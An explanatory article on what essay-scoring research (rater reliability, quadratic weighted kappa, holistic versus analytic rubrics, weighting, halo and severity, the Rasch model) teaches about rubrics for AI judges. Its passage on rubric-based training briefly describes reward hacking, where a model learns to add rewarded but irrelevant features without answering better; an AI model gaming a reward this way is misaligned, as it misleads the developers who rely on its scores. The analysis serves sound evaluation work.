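# Lessons from essay scoring for rubrics used by AI judges

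## Essay scoring, rubrics and AI judges: the basic ideas

Essay scoring means giving a piece of writing a number or a grade. Schools, universities and testing companies usually do it with a rubric, a written list of criteria, often with described score levels and a weight for each criterion. The person who assigns the score is the rater. Large language models can now also be raters, and AI developers rely on them to score answers written by other language models. A model used this way is an AI judge, and it often works from a rubric much like a school's. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) point out in *Autorubric* that educational measurement has decades of methods for designing rubrics and checking raters, but nobody has yet applied them systematically to AI judges.

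Rubrics exist because readers without a common standard disagree, and by more than most people expect. In a classic demonstration at the Educational Testing Service (ETS), the American testing organisation, Diederich, French and Carlton collected grades from 53 readers on 300 papers by college freshmen (*Factors in Judgments of Writing Ability*, 1961). The readers were college English teachers, social scientists, natural scientists, writers and editors, lawyers and business executives. They graded on a nine-point scale. The researchers imposed no common standard because they wanted to find out where the disagreements came from.

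Of the 300 papers, 94% received at least seven of the nine possible grades, and no paper received fewer than five. Any seven different grades on a nine-point scale must include a 3 or lower and a 7 or higher, so readers disagreed at least that widely on nearly every paper. This count exaggerates the disagreement a little, because one eccentric reader among the 53 is enough to add a grade. The typical agreement between two readers is a fairer guide, but it was also low. The median correlation (a measure explained below) was 0.31, where 1 would mean that two readers' grades rose and fell exactly together.

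More than half of the variation in the grades was either random or peculiar to one reader. The rest came from a common core of agreement on general merit and from what the researchers called "schools of thought". They found five of these schools using factor analysis, a statistical method that picks out groups of readers whose grades move together. *Paul B. Diederich?* (Haswell, 2014) lists the qualities that the five factors stood for: ideas, mechanics, organization, wording and "flavor", roughly the personal character of the prose. Readers' professions explained less than one might guess, since readers in each field agreed slightly better with the English teachers than with one another.

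Diederich later used these results to build a rubric with eight criteria, each on a five-point scale. The rater weighted the points and added them up. Researchers used the rubric for more than two decades. According to Haswell, Diederich wanted to give teachers a shared vocabulary for settling their differences, and never meant the scale to reduce a paper to a single number. Later writers on assessment, including Haswell, still attacked the 1961 study as reductive. Their objection has some force. If one reader prizes ideas and another prizes organization, a rubric can bring their scores together, but partly by limiting how much each can rely on their own judgment. Whether that is an improvement depends on what the score is for.

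### Construct, reliability and validity

The construct is the quality that a test is meant to measure, such as the ability to argue in writing. Nobody can observe it directly, so a rater has to infer it from an essay written on one topic on one day.

Reliability is how consistent scores are, whether between raters or when the same rater scores an essay again a week later. Validity, which is harder to judge, is whether the scores support the conclusions people draw from them. In *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, a 1995 article that influenced much later work, Messick argues that validity concerns the meaning of a score and is not a fixed property of a test. For example, the same essay mark may be good evidence of a pupil's spelling but poor evidence of their reasoning.

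Messick names two major threats to validity and says that both operate in every assessment. Construct underrepresentation means that the test leaves out important parts of the construct, as when a rubric for persuasive writing lists structure, grammar and vocabulary but has no criterion for whether the argument holds up. Construct-irrelevant variance means that scores differ because of something other than the construct.

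Irrelevant influences can raise or lower a score. Bad handwriting may lower the score on a test of argument. Messick's own example of such irrelevant difficulty is a test of subject knowledge with questions so wordy that poor readers fail it. Irrelevant easiness raises scores, as when a reading test uses a passage that some candidates already know, or when a candidate has found a trick that gains marks without better writing. Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, add the current example of a candidate who hands in the AI's own reply on a test of working with AI.

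What counts as irrelevant is contentious, as Messick says. Skill at explaining mathematics looks irrelevant in a test of mathematical knowledge. But if the construct is the broader "mathematical power" described in American teaching standards of the time, that skill belongs in the score. So one must define the construct before calling any variance irrelevant, and a rubric is hard to fault or defend if its author never did so.

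### What more raters can and cannot fix

It helps to write a single score as a sum:

observed score = construct + irrelevant influences + random error

Classical test theory, the textbook version, has only two terms, a true score and an error. *Has Automated Essay Scoring Reached Sufficient Accuracy?* (Uto, 2026) defines the true score as the average that a whole population of raters would give. Despite its name, the true score is therefore a consensus, and it includes anything that sways raters in general. The three-part version splits that consensus into the part testers want to measure and the part they don't.

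Suppose an essay deserves a 6 for its argument, but its handwriting leads every rater to take off one point. Its true score is then 5. One rater, feeling generous, gives it a 6, and another, who is tired, gives it a 4, so their average is 5. Averaging shrinks the random error because independent errors partly cancel. With two raters the variance of the error (its average squared size) halves, and with ten it falls to a tenth. But every rater shares the handwriting penalty, so even a thousand more raters would not bring the average closer to 6. Messick makes the same point in his definition, which describes irrelevant variance as *reliable* variance.

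Reliability has an exact definition in these terms. It is the variance of the true scores divided by the variance of the observed scores, so it runs from 0 (all noise) to 1 (no noise). If two equally noisy raters make independent errors, the true score is the only thing their marks have in common, and the correlation between them equals the reliability of one rater. The gain from extra raters then follows from the Spearman–Brown formula, which Peh and colleagues give for lengthening a test and which works the same way for interchangeable raters:

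reliability of the average of k raters = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Here r is the reliability of one rater. Using the 0.31 from the 1961 study gives rough estimates of 0.47 for the reliability of the average of two such readers, 0.69 for five, 0.82 for ten, and about 0.96 for all 53. The average of all 53 is almost perfectly repeatable, but that doesn't show whether flavor ought to count.

Zhang (2013), in *Contrasting Automated and Human Scoring of Essays*, reports that tests for admission or licensing typically use more than one rater per response and call in an adjudicator if the scores differ too much. Using several raters also dilutes one rater's faults, such as severity, the habit of scoring lower than colleagues do on the same work. But this depends on the raters' errors being independent. Asking one AI judge the same question ten times averages out the variation between runs but doesn't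 remove the judge's consistent biases.

### Correlation and quadratic weighted kappa

Most of the studies of essay scoring report one of two measures of agreement. One is correlation, which runs from −1 to 1 and shows how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together, but ignores their level. If one rater gives three essays 1, 2 and 3, and another gives them 3, 4 and 5, the correlation is 1, even though the second rater scored every essay two points higher. On an exam with a pass mark, that difference can determine who passes.

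Quadratic weighted kappa takes the level into account. It compares the gaps between two raters' scores with the gaps that chance would produce:

kappa = 1 − (average squared gap, same essay) / (average squared gap, scores paired at random)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The formula squares the difference between the two scores, so one disagreement of three points counts as much as nine disagreements of one point.

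An example from Doewes, Kurdhi and Saxena's *Evaluating Quadratic Weighted Kappa as the Standard Performance Metric* can be worked by hand. One rater gives three essays 1, 2 and 3, and the other gives them 2, 1 and 3. The gaps are 1, 1 and 0, so the average squared gap is 2/3. The chance figure comes from pairing each of the first rater's scores with each of the second's, which gives nine squared gaps that add up to 12 and average 4/3. Kappa is 1 − (2/3)/(4/3), or 0.50. The same calculation for the generous rater in the previous example (1, 2, 3 against 3, 4, 5) gives 0.25, although the correlation was 1.

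If both raters now give the third essay a 4 instead of a 3, kappa rises from 0.50 to just under 0.79, even though they agree and disagree on the same essays as before, by the same amounts. The scores are more spread out, so pairing them at random produces bigger gaps, and the same disagreements are smaller by comparison. This matters because, as Doewes and colleagues note, a widely cited rule for accepting an essay-scoring machine requires a kappa of at least 0.70 with human raters. Kappas from different scales or different sets of essays are not directly comparable. Kappa has nonetheless been the field's standard measure for over two decades, according to *Quadratic Weighted Kappa Is Not Enough for Evaluating Automated Essay Scoring Models* (2026).

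Noise in the human scores also limits how high a machine's kappa can go. Uto simulated 1,000 essays with known true scores from 0 to 10 and two raters whose errors had a standard deviation of two points. The two raters reached a kappa of 0.68 with each other. A scorer that returned every true score exactly reached only 0.89 against the raters' average. So a machine can agree with people better than they agree with each other and still have room to improve. High agreement with people is evidence that a machine scores as they do, including their faults. Since the true score is itself a consensus of raters, a machine that learns to penalize bad handwriting as they do will gain kappa.

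### How an AI judge applies a rubric

A language model takes in text and produces text. To use one as a judge, a developer writes a prompt that contains the original question, the answer to be judged, the rubric or a single criterion from it, and instructions on how to reply. The model returns a verdict, and ordinary software collects the verdicts and does the arithmetic.

*Autorubric*, an open-source toolkit by Rao and Callison-Burch, for example, sends the model a separate request for each criterion to limit halo, the spread of an overall impression into the scores on particular criteria. The model replies that the answer meets the criterion, does not meet it, or gives too little information to tell, and adds one or two sentences of reasoning that cite evidence from the answer. Some rubrics use one overall score instead, and some criteria have several levels rather than two. The written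 reasons help people audit the results, but Rao and Callison-Burch caution that models' explanations are rationalisations after the fact and cannot replace human review.

Google's Gemini 3 Flash matched the human graders on 78.0% of 819 yes-or-no decisions about students' answers in college chemistry, and on 80.7% after seeing five graded examples. In a second test, the toolkit ran two judges, Gemini 3 Flash and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, on research reports by three AI systems, with 931 criteria spread over 65 questions. The judges gave the same verdict in 78.5% of cases, with a kappa of 0.53. Together, these two figures imply that chance alone would have produced agreement of about 54%, which can easily happen when both judges credit well over half of what they see. Both judges are small, older models by the standards of late 2026, so the results are more informative about the method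 of checking than about what the best judges can do.

### From verdicts to a score

The usual way to combine yes-or-no verdicts is a weighted sum. Count each criterion as 1 if the answer meets it and 0 if it does not, multiply by the criterion's weight, add up, and divide by the total weight:

score = (w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + wₙvₙ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ)

Here v is a verdict and w is a weight, and the result lies between 0 and 1. For example, a rubric for the question "Why is the sky blue?" might have three criteria, with weights invented for this example. Answer A gives the right explanation in dense jargon. Answer B gives the wrong explanation, that the sky reflects the sea, but it uses plain language and recommends a book.

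| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explains that air scatters blue light more than red | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Uses language that a twelve-year-old could follow | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Suggests something further to read | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| **Score** | | **5/10 = 0.5** | **5/10 = 0.5** |

The wrong answer ties with the right one, and with equal weights it would win by 2/3 to 1/3. Yang, Pan and colleagues (2026) give a similar case in *Not All Criteria Matter*, in which an answer that gets the capital of France wrong outscores a correct one because it has a heading and a friendly closing. In Messick's terms, the heading is irrelevant easiness. The rubric rewards it, so even a judge that applied every criterion correctly would still award the points.

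*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) calls this property of the formula "compensation": easy criteria make up for a critical one that the answer missed. Better weights reduce it, but somebody has to choose them. For example, raising the first weight in the table from 5 to 10 changes the scores to 0.67 and 0.33. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) has a language model write the rubric and label each criterion essential, important, optional or a pitfall, where "essential" means that an answer is invalid without it. A weighted sum doesn't fully enforce that definition, because an answer that misses an essential criterion loses only that criterion's weight. Yang and colleagues have a model compare the criteria two at a time and compute the weights from the results. In their tests, these weights ranked answers more accurately than equal weights did.

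Many rubrics also include penalties, which are criteria with negative weights. Suppose the table also had a criterion "states something false", with a weight of −4. If the software subtracts the penalty from B's points and still divides by 10, A keeps its 0.5 and B drops to 0.1. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) instead gives credit for avoiding the fault and divides by the sum of the weights' absolute values, here 14. A then scores 0.64 and B 0.36. Both methods rank A above B, but the same answer can score 0.1 in one paper and 0.36 in another.

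Developers use rubric scores from AI judges to compare models. *LifeSearch* (2026), a test of AI agents that research everyday questions and write reports, has an AI judge pass or fail each report on every criterion, applies weights that human annotators assigned, and averages the results over all tasks. Developers also use rubric scores to train models. In rubric-based reinforcement learning, a model writes several answers to a question, an AI judge scores them against the rubric, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) finds rubric-like criteria in the training or data pipelines that the developers of Kimi K2, GLM-5, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V4 describe, though the published accounts are often incomplete.

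Flaws in the rubric do more harm when it is used for training. In a comparison, an irrelevant feature that affects scores, such as the friendly closing, misplaces some answers in the ranking. In training, the model learns over thousands of rounds to produce that feature. This can lead to reward hacking, in which a model raises its reward without doing the task any better.

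## One overall score or several separate ones

The two answers about the blue sky tied because software added up separate verdicts. A teacher who graded each answer as a whole would almost certainly not have rated them equal. So the scoring format, as well as the criteria, can decide which work ranks higher.

### How each format works

In holistic scoring, the rater reads the whole piece, usually quickly, and compares it with descriptions of the levels on a single scale, which are often illustrated with sample essays. The rater then records the number of the level that fits best. If an essay has strong ideas but weak spelling, the rater weighs one against the other mentally.

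In analytic scoring, the rater gives a separate score on each criterion, for example 1 to 5 for content, for organization and for grammar. The rater may or may not then combine these scores into a total, as Popham explains in *What's Wrong and What's Right with Rubrics*, an article for the American educators' association ASCD.

A checklist divides the score further. Each criterion is a yes-or-no question, such as whether a letter has a greeting. Rubrics for AI judges often take this form.

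Primary-trait scoring uses one scale, as holistic scoring does, but the rater scores only the quality that the task depends on. The designer first decides what the writing has to achieve, such as persuading a hostile reader, and then describes what weak and strong attempts at it look like. The drawback is that each new task needs a new scale. In *A Comparison of the Effects of Analytic and Holistic Rating Scale Types*, Carr (2000) places such task-specific scales at one end of a range and generic scales that serve many tasks at the other.

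In practice the labels overlap. Schipolowski and Böhme (2016), in *Assessment of Writing Ability in Secondary Education*, classify the formats by whether the rater judges the whole text or single aspects of it, and by whether the result is one score or several. They also use "semi-holistic" scales, on which the rater considers the whole text but judges only one aspect, such as content or language. Many other researchers would call those scales analytic. "Analytic scoring" can therefore mean three broad scales in one study and fourteen yes-or-no questions in another, which explains some of the conflicting results below.

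One of the tasks that Schipolowski and Böhme gave to German pupils makes a good example. An elderly woman has written to the local newspaper to complain that young people on the bus don't offer her a seat, which she takes as proof that manners are declining. The pupils had to reply with convincing arguments. Here is an invented reply:

> Dear Editor, I do not agree with the letter about young people on the bus. It is wrong to say that our manners are getting worse. Young people today are polite, and nobody should say that they are not. I hope your readers will think about this. Yours faithfully, Jonas

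Suppose a checklist has five items of equal weight: the reply is written as a letter, states a position, gives at least one reason for it, addresses the newspaper's readers, and has no spelling or punctuation errors. Jonas gives no reason for his position but meets the other four items, so he scores 4 out of 5.

Suppose level 2 of a five-level holistic scale reads "takes a position but supports it only by repeating it, even if the language is correct". That describes Jonas's letter exactly, so he gets a 2. The letter would also land near the bottom of a primary-trait scale for persuasiveness. It gets a good mark on the checklist and a poor one on the holistic scale, although no rater has made a mistake.

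### Weights, pass marks and gates

The obvious repair is to give the missing reason more weight. How much more depends on what the score is for.

If the test has a pass mark, the calculation is simple. Let s be the criterion's share of the total weight. A letter that fails this criterion and meets every other one scores 1 − s. To make sure that such a letter fails, 1 − s has to be below the pass mark p:

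s > 1 − p

With a pass mark of 60%, the reason needs more than 40% of the weight for an answer without it to fail. If the other four items keep a weight of 1 each, a weight of 2 for the reason is too little (Jonas scores 4/6, or 67%) and a weight of 3 is enough (4/7, or 57%).

Ranking is more demanding. To guarantee that a letter without a reason never beats a letter with one, the reason has to be worth more than all the other items combined, which means more than half of the total. Only one criterion can be worth that much, so no set of weights can protect two or three essential criteria in this way.

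Teachers' grading has the same weakness. *Analytic or Holistic* (Jönsson and Balan, 2018) describes Swedish teachers who set grades by adding up or averaging test results, so pupils who had not met every requirement could still pass if their total was high enough.

A gate avoids the problem by taking the essential criterion out of the sum. A text that fails this criterion scores zero or cannot score above some cap. In Schipolowski and Böhme's checklist, for example, a pupil who had not understood the task automatically failed the other content criteria. But with a gate, one wrong verdict can change the score a lot. Whether a gate is safe therefore depends on how reliably raters can apply a single criterion.

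### Reliability in human scoring

Schipolowski and Böhme measured this by having raters score the same texts both ways. In their study, 1,365 eighth-graders at 55 German schools wrote persuasive and informative pieces that averaged under 100 words on most tasks. One group of seven raters used a five-level holistic scale and three semi-holistic scales with four levels each. Another group of seven used a checklist of 14 yes-or-no criteria. Raters trained for about 80 hours on each system. The table shows how well two raters agreed. The researchers treat the agreement measures as comparable, and 1 means perfect agreement on each.

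| Part of the writing | Scale for the whole text | Typical single yes-or-no criterion | Sum of the yes-or-no criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | 0.69 | 0.46 | 0.73 |
| Content | 0.71 | 0.46 | 0.60 |
| Style or structure | 0.62 | 0.49 | 0.63 |
| Language | 0.66 | 0.44 | 0.67 |

Raters agreed least on the single criteria, although a yes-or-no question looks like the easiest kind to agree on. One likely reason is that many texts are borderline. Two raters who differ slightly about a pupil's vocabulary may be one level apart on a scale, but on a checklist they give opposite answers. Agreement on vocabulary was so poor on every task that the researchers dropped the criterion from their later analyses, and it would have been a poor choice for a requirement that every text must pass.

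Adding up the criteria recovered most of the lost reliability, because some of the errors cancelled. The total had a reliability of 0.73, whereas the Spearman–Brown formula would predict about 0.92 if the 14 criteria were interchangeable measures with independent errors. The total fell short because the criteria measure partly different things, and because one rater answered all 14 questions about a text, so that rater's general strictness or generosity did not cancel.

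The two systems nonetheless measured much the same abilities. After a statistical correction for disagreement between raters, matching scores from the two systems (content with content, language with language) correlated at between 0.81 and 1, except for content scores on an informative task, which correlated at 0.63.

An experiment by Jönsson and Balan favours splitting the judgment up. They randomly divided 24 teachers into two groups to grade four 12-year-olds, each of whom had written four pieces in English as a foreign language. Thirteen teachers graded each piece as it came in and then gave a final grade. The other eleven saw all the pieces at the end and gave only a final grade. The first group agreed on 66% of final grades and the second on 46%. Within each group, teachers ranked the pupils almost identically (average correlations of 0.97 and 0.94), so they disagreed mostly about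 which grade a given standard deserved. Jönsson and Balan call the first method analytic, but it divides the judgment by assignment rather than by criterion, and four pupils is a very small sample. The result supports making several smaller decisions more than it supports any particular kind of rubric.

Jönsson and Svingby's earlier review of the wider literature, *The Use of Scoring Rubrics* (2007), covers 75 studies and concludes that rubrics can make scoring more reliable, especially if they are analytic, specific to the topic, and accompanied by sample work or rater training. Schipolowski and Böhme point out that "analytic" in this literature often means broad rating scales like their semi-holistic ones, which may explain the apparent conflict with the German results. Jönsson and Balan also note that most of the assessments in the review still fell below the usual threshold for acceptable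 reliability.

### Feedback, cost and validity

Edward White, the best-known advocate of holistic scoring, admitted that one number does little to describe a pupil's writing. This matters most when a writer's skills are uneven. Carr cites a study of 100 essays by advanced learners of English in which scores for organization and coherence had almost no correlation (0.08) with grammatical accuracy. Two of those learners could get the same middling overall score when one needs help with organization and the other with grammar.

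More criteria don't always make feedback better. Agreement between raters on a single criterion is about 0.46, so one rater might call a pupil's text structure inadequate when another would have called it adequate. Schipolowski and Böhme doubt that feedback on individual criteria is justified at that level of agreement. Combining criteria makes the feedback more reliable but less specific, and the checklist was meant to provide specific feedback. Raters also have a limited capacity for fine distinctions. Hamp-Lyons and Henning, whose work Carr reviews, tried scales with five and seven parts and suggested cutting them to about three, partly because of the mental load on raters.

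Holistic scoring is cheaper because a rater makes one decision per essay and needs less training, which helps a testing programme whose raters change often. Carr thought White's strongest argument was that holistic scoring made it practical to test writing by having people write.

The evidence on validity is much thinner. Jonsson and Svingby found no support for the idea that using a rubric in itself makes judgments valid. Somebody has to validate the rubric, and few people do. A 2010 review by Reddy and Andrade of rubrics in higher education found that some studies mentioned pilot or reliability tests but very few reported the results.

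Holistic scores are especially hard to interpret because the same scale can measure different things for different writers. Research that Carr summarizes suggests that content and organization influence raters most when the writers are native speakers. Another researcher found that five simple measures, such as error rate and words per sentence, accounted for 84% of the variation in holistic scores for intermediate learners of English.

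Carr found that changing the type of scale on the English placement test at the University of California, Los Angeles, altered what the writing section measured, and concluded that total scores from before and after the change may not be comparable. The German study found far more overlap between formats, perhaps because most of its pupils were writing in their first language and had more even skills. When test-takers have uneven skills, changing the format may change what the test measures.

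### The trouble with neat grids

Most analytic rubrics are tables that list the criteria down the side and give each one the same number of levels. *Common Structural Design Features of Rubrics May Represent a Threat to Validity* (Humphry and Heldsinger, 2014) found that this layout can defeat the purpose of separate scores.

One study examined a writing test that about 87,000 pupils in Western Australia took each year. Raters scored each story on nine criteria, most of them from 0 to 7. The totals fell into roughly three groups, around 9, 18 and 27, which are the totals for straight 1s, straight 2s and straight 3s, although the same pupils' reading and mathematics scores spread out smoothly. About 55% of pupils had the same score on at least seven of the nine criteria.

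The obvious explanation was a halo effect, in which a rater's general impression of a story influences every score they give it. To test this, the researchers had nine different raters score each story, each on a single criterion and without seeing the others' scores. The pattern persisted, so one rater's general impression could not be the main cause.

Next they looked at the wording. A story at level 2 for form had "a beginning and a complication", and a story at level 2 for organization had two or more connected ideas. A story that meets the first description almost always meets the second. Removing such overlaps helped only a little.

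The test's designers finally solved the problem by abandoning the grid. They compared about 100 sample stories and gave each criterion only as many levels as they could tell apart, with seven for vocabulary and sentence structure but three for paragraphing. The pile-ups disappeared and did not return in any of the three following years that the researchers report. In a separate study, scores from the new rubric correlated at 0.92 with a ranking that 20 judges produced by comparing stories in pairs. The redesign also replaced several of the criteria, so the change in the number of levels may not be the only reason for the improvement.

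This repair also changed the weights. Adding the scores makes a criterion worth up to 6 points count three times as much as one worth up to 2. In the new rubric, spelling, vocabulary, sentence structure and punctuation together made up 22 of the 42 points, and ideas made up 5. The designers had set the number of levels by what readers could distinguish rather than by each criterion's importance. Anyone who varies the number of levels between criteria should therefore set the weights separately.

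### Holistic and analytic scores from language models

*LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (Kucia, Chakraborty and Wróblewska, 2026) tested five language models on three sets of human-scored essays. ASAP 2.0 has persuasive essays by American pupils, each with one overall score from 1 to 6. ELLIPSE has essays by English learners, scored from 1 to 5 on six traits: cohesion, syntax, vocabulary, phraseology, grammar and conventions. DREsS also has essays by learners, scored on three traits. The researchers gave each model either the full rubric text or just the names of the traits and the scale.

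Meta's Llama 3.1 70B did best on all three sets. Its highest quadratic weighted kappa with the human scores was 0.60 on ASAP 2.0, 0.41 on DREsS and 0.32 on ELLIPSE. The last two figures are averages over the traits. The models seem to have handled one overall score better than several separate ones.

However, the two formats were not tested on the same essays. ASAP 2.0 and ELLIPSE differ in their writers, tasks, human raters and scales, and any of these could explain the gap. Part of the gap probably arises because human scores were more spread out on ASAP 2.0 (a standard deviation of 1.01 points, against 0.58 to 0.69 for the ELLIPSE traits), which raises kappa. The ELLIPSE figure is also an average of traits with very different results. On cohesion, Llama 3.1 70B reached a kappa of 0.57 and missed the human scores by an average of 0.43 points, compared with 0.60 points on ASAP 2.0. On grammar,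 its kappa was 0.20, mainly because it scored about a full point below the human raters. A study in which the same model scored the same essays in both formats, as Schipolowski and Böhme did with people, would give a clearer comparison.

The comparison of prompts is fairer because the essays stay the same. On ASAP 2.0, the full rubric text raised agreement for all five models, with kappa for Llama 3.1 70B rising from 0.53 to 0.60. On DREsS, all five did better with trait names alone. Results on ELLIPSE were mixed, as two models did better with names alone, two did better with the full text, and one showed no difference. The strongest model's agreement on ELLIPSE fell from 0.32 to 0.24 with the full text. Kucia and colleagues suggest that long descriptions of several traits interfere with one another, but they didn't test this. All five models are open-weight and far behind the best models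 of late 2026, which may handle long instructions better.

A judge can consider the criteria one at a time or all together. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared the two approaches on the same material. The paper is mainly about decision models, which are cheap classifiers that return probabilities for a fixed set of answers and write no explanation. These models read the whole rubric at once, so the researchers also ran ordinary language models that way. The language models were GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, all from their makers' cheaper ranges. They scored about 5,000 pairs of an answer and a criterion from nine human-scored datasets, including ELLIPSE.

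The two methods differed only in whether the judge received one criterion per request or the whole rubric at once. Both produced a separate verdict on every criterion, so the comparison did not test holistic scoring as schools use the term.

Whether the judge read the whole rubric made little difference to accuracy in most cases. Of the 27 comparisons (three judges on nine sets), four showed a clear difference, two in each direction. Reading the whole rubric lowered Luna's accuracy by 5.3 percentage points on one set of answers to everyday questions and Gemini's by 4.5 points on a set of assistant replies. On ELLIPSE, it raised their accuracy by 5.9 and 6.1 points, respectively. Only the ELLIPSE gains remained clear after a correction for the number of comparisons, and accuracy there was low to begin with. Luna's exact agreement with the human scores rose from 14% to 20%, and Gemini's from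 30% to 36%, while one human rater matched the average of the others 51% of the time.

Luna's gain on ELLIPSE was also uneven. Its accuracy rose from 13% to 31% on syntax but fell from 45% to 33% on cohesion, which brought the two figures closer together. That would fit a halo effect, but the researchers did not test for one.

Changing the method altered between 12% and 24% of a judge's individual verdicts, but around half of this apparent effect was ordinary variation from run to run. When Rao and Callison-Burch repeated a sample of the whole-rubric requests without changing them, 7% to 14% of the verdicts still changed.

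Judging one criterion at a time took almost five times as many requests, but raised Luna's and Gemini's bills by only about 80%. The researchers think this is mostly because much of a judge's work is producing reasoning and explanations, which it has to do for every criterion whether it judges them together or separately.

### Choosing a format

Holistic scoring suits decisions about groups, or about whole pieces of work, where nobody needs to know the reasons. Schipolowski and Böhme recommend it for monitoring standards across a state, and the Higher Education Quality Council of Ontario favours it for large-scale assessment in its guide for universities (HEQCO, 2020). It also suits a developer who only wants to know which of two AI systems writes better essays. The results on ASAP 2.0 support giving an AI judge the full description of each score level.

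Analytic scoring is useful for giving feedback to one writer or showing a developer where a model is weak. Evidence from human scoring suggests using a few broad scales with deliberately chosen weights, and letting the number of levels vary between criteria. For AI judges, both short and long descriptions are worth testing on a sample that people have scored, since neither worked better in every case.

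Checklists work best when the criteria are close to matters of fact, such as whether a medical answer states the dose, and when the rubric's author can list everything important in advance. They work poorly for qualities that come in degrees, such as vocabulary. Primary-trait scoring makes sense when one quality determines whether the work succeeds and enough people will do the same task to justify writing a scale for it.

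A rubric can also combine the two formats. The Australian raters gave an overall score as well as scores for the separate criteria, and the redesigned rubric kept both. A large gap between the overall score and the criterion scores is useful information. If Jonas's letter gets 4 out of 5 on the checklist but a 2 for overall quality, either the checklist is missing something or the overall judgment is unfair, and someone should read the letter again.

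## Severity, halo and central tendency in human raters

Raters have scoring habits that a rubric doesn't control, whatever its format. Researchers call these rater effects. The most common is severity, the tendency to score lower than other raters do on the same work. Its opposite is leniency. Halo occurs when a rater's overall impression, or the score on one criterion, influences the scores on other criteria. Central tendency is overuse of the middle of the scale.

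Each effect produces a different pattern in a table of scores. In this invented example, three raters score the same four essays from 1 to 6 on content, organization and language, in that order.

| Essay | Anna | Ben | Carla |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6, 5, 6 | 5, 4, 5 | 4, 4, 4 |
| 2 | 6, 2, 5 | 5, 1, 4 | 4, 4, 4 |
| 3 | 2, 5, 3 | 1, 4, 2 | 3, 3, 3 |
| 4 | 2, 3, 2 | 1, 2, 1 | 3, 3, 3 |

Ben always gives one point less than Anna, so their scores correlate at 1 although they never agree. The table can't show whether Ben is strict or Anna is generous, because severity is relative. Finding out would require scores that a panel of experts had agreed on.

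Carla's scores show halo within each cell. She gives essay 2 the same score on every criterion, although Anna and Ben both thought it had strong content and poor organization. Across the four essays, Anna's content and organization scores are almost uncorrelated (−0.19), while Carla's are perfectly correlated.

Carla's scores show central tendency when read down the column, because they are all 3s and 4s, the two middle levels. Central tendency is a separate fault from halo, though Carla has both. A rater who only avoided extremes might have given essay 2 a 4, a 3 and a 4, which would still show that organization is its weak point. A rater with only halo might have given essay 1 all 6s and essay 4 all 1s.

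Carla could easily pass an ordinary reliability check, because her totals correlate at 0.88 with Anna's. But a pupil who wanted to know what to work on would learn nothing from Carla's totals.

### Early studies and a muddle over measurement

The American psychologist Edward Thorndike described halo in 1920, using ratings that army officers had given their men. *Procedures in employment psychology*, an early textbook, gives some of his figures. When one judge rated 137 aviation cadets, the ratings for intelligence correlated at 0.51 with those for physique, 0.58 with leadership and 0.64 with character. In ratings by eight judges, general ability as an officer had an average correlation of 0.67 with flying ability, a highly specialized skill. The correlation between intelligence and physique seems too high, but the ratings alone can't show how closely the two are really related.

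Other psychologists soon added leniency, severity and a "fear of making distinctions" to the list. *Rating the Ratings* (Saal, Downey and Lahey, 1980) reviewed more than 20 recent articles and found four ways of calculating halo, three of calculating leniency or severity, and four of calculating central tendency or the related "restriction of range". Restriction of range covers scores bunched anywhere on the scale, so a rater who gives everyone a 5 out of 6 restricts the range without showing central tendency.

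The invented table shows how two of these calculations can disagree. The most popular test for severity compared the average score with the midpoint of the scale. The 36 scores in the table average 3.44 and the midpoint is 3.5, so this test finds hardly any severity. Another test compares the raters' averages with each other. Anna's is 3.92 and Ben's is 2.92, a large difference that counts as severity under this test.

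The same three researchers had also asked police sergeants to rate their subordinates on two kinds of form, and which form showed less halo depended on the statistic used. The first form showed less when they measured halo by the correlations between criteria, but the second showed less when they measured it by how much each officer's scores varied from one criterion to another. A third method showed no difference.

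*Beyond reliability*, a recent study of people who rate performances in simulations, notes that there is still no standard way to calculate halo. The study counts a rater as extremely strict, a "hawk", if their average is at least two standard deviations below the mean. That rule can work in a large group, but it can't identify a hawk in a panel of four, because one of four numbers can't lie that far from their mean.

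### The many-facet Rasch model

Ben's severity was easy to see because all three raters scored every essay. In a real exam, usually only one or two of the many raters score each essay, so a low average may mean a strict rater or a weak batch of essays. The language-testing researcher Thomas Eckes gives an example in the Council of Europe's *Many-Facet Rasch Measurement* (2009). Two raters on a German exam for foreign students had almost identical averages, 3.48 and 3.45, on a scale from 2 to 5. When adjusted for the ability of the students they had scored, the averages were 3.94 and 3.15. The first rater was lenient but had scored weaker essays, and the second was severe.

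The adjustment comes from the many-facet Rasch model, which Linacre set out in 1989 as an extension of a model by the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch. A facet is anything that affects scores systematically, such as the writer, the criterion or the rater. The model predicts which of two neighbouring scores, k or k − 1, a rater will give:

log-odds of k over k − 1 = writer ability − criterion difficulty − rater severity − threshold for k

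The odds are the probability of the higher score divided by the probability of the lower one, and the log-odds are their natural logarithm. When the log-odds are 0, the two scores are equally likely. Each extra unit, called a logit, multiplies the odds by about 2.7. The threshold is the extra difficulty of moving up to the higher score.

Suppose a writer has an ability of 1, the criterion has a difficulty of 0 and the threshold is 0.5. With a rater of severity 0, the log-odds are 1 − 0 − 0 − 0.5 = 0.5, or odds of about 1.65 to 1, so the rater gives the higher of the two scores with a probability of 0.62. With a rater of severity 1, the log-odds are −0.5 and the probability falls to 0.38, so the same essay is more likely to get the lower score.

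These probabilities assume that the score will be one of the two neighbours. To get probabilities for a whole scale, one applies the formula to each step. On a scale of 0, 1 and 2, with thresholds of −0.5 and 0.5, the same writer can expect:

| Rater severity | Score of 0 | Score of 1 | Score of 2 | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.08 | 0.35 | 0.57 | 1.50 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.45 | 0.27 | 1.00 |

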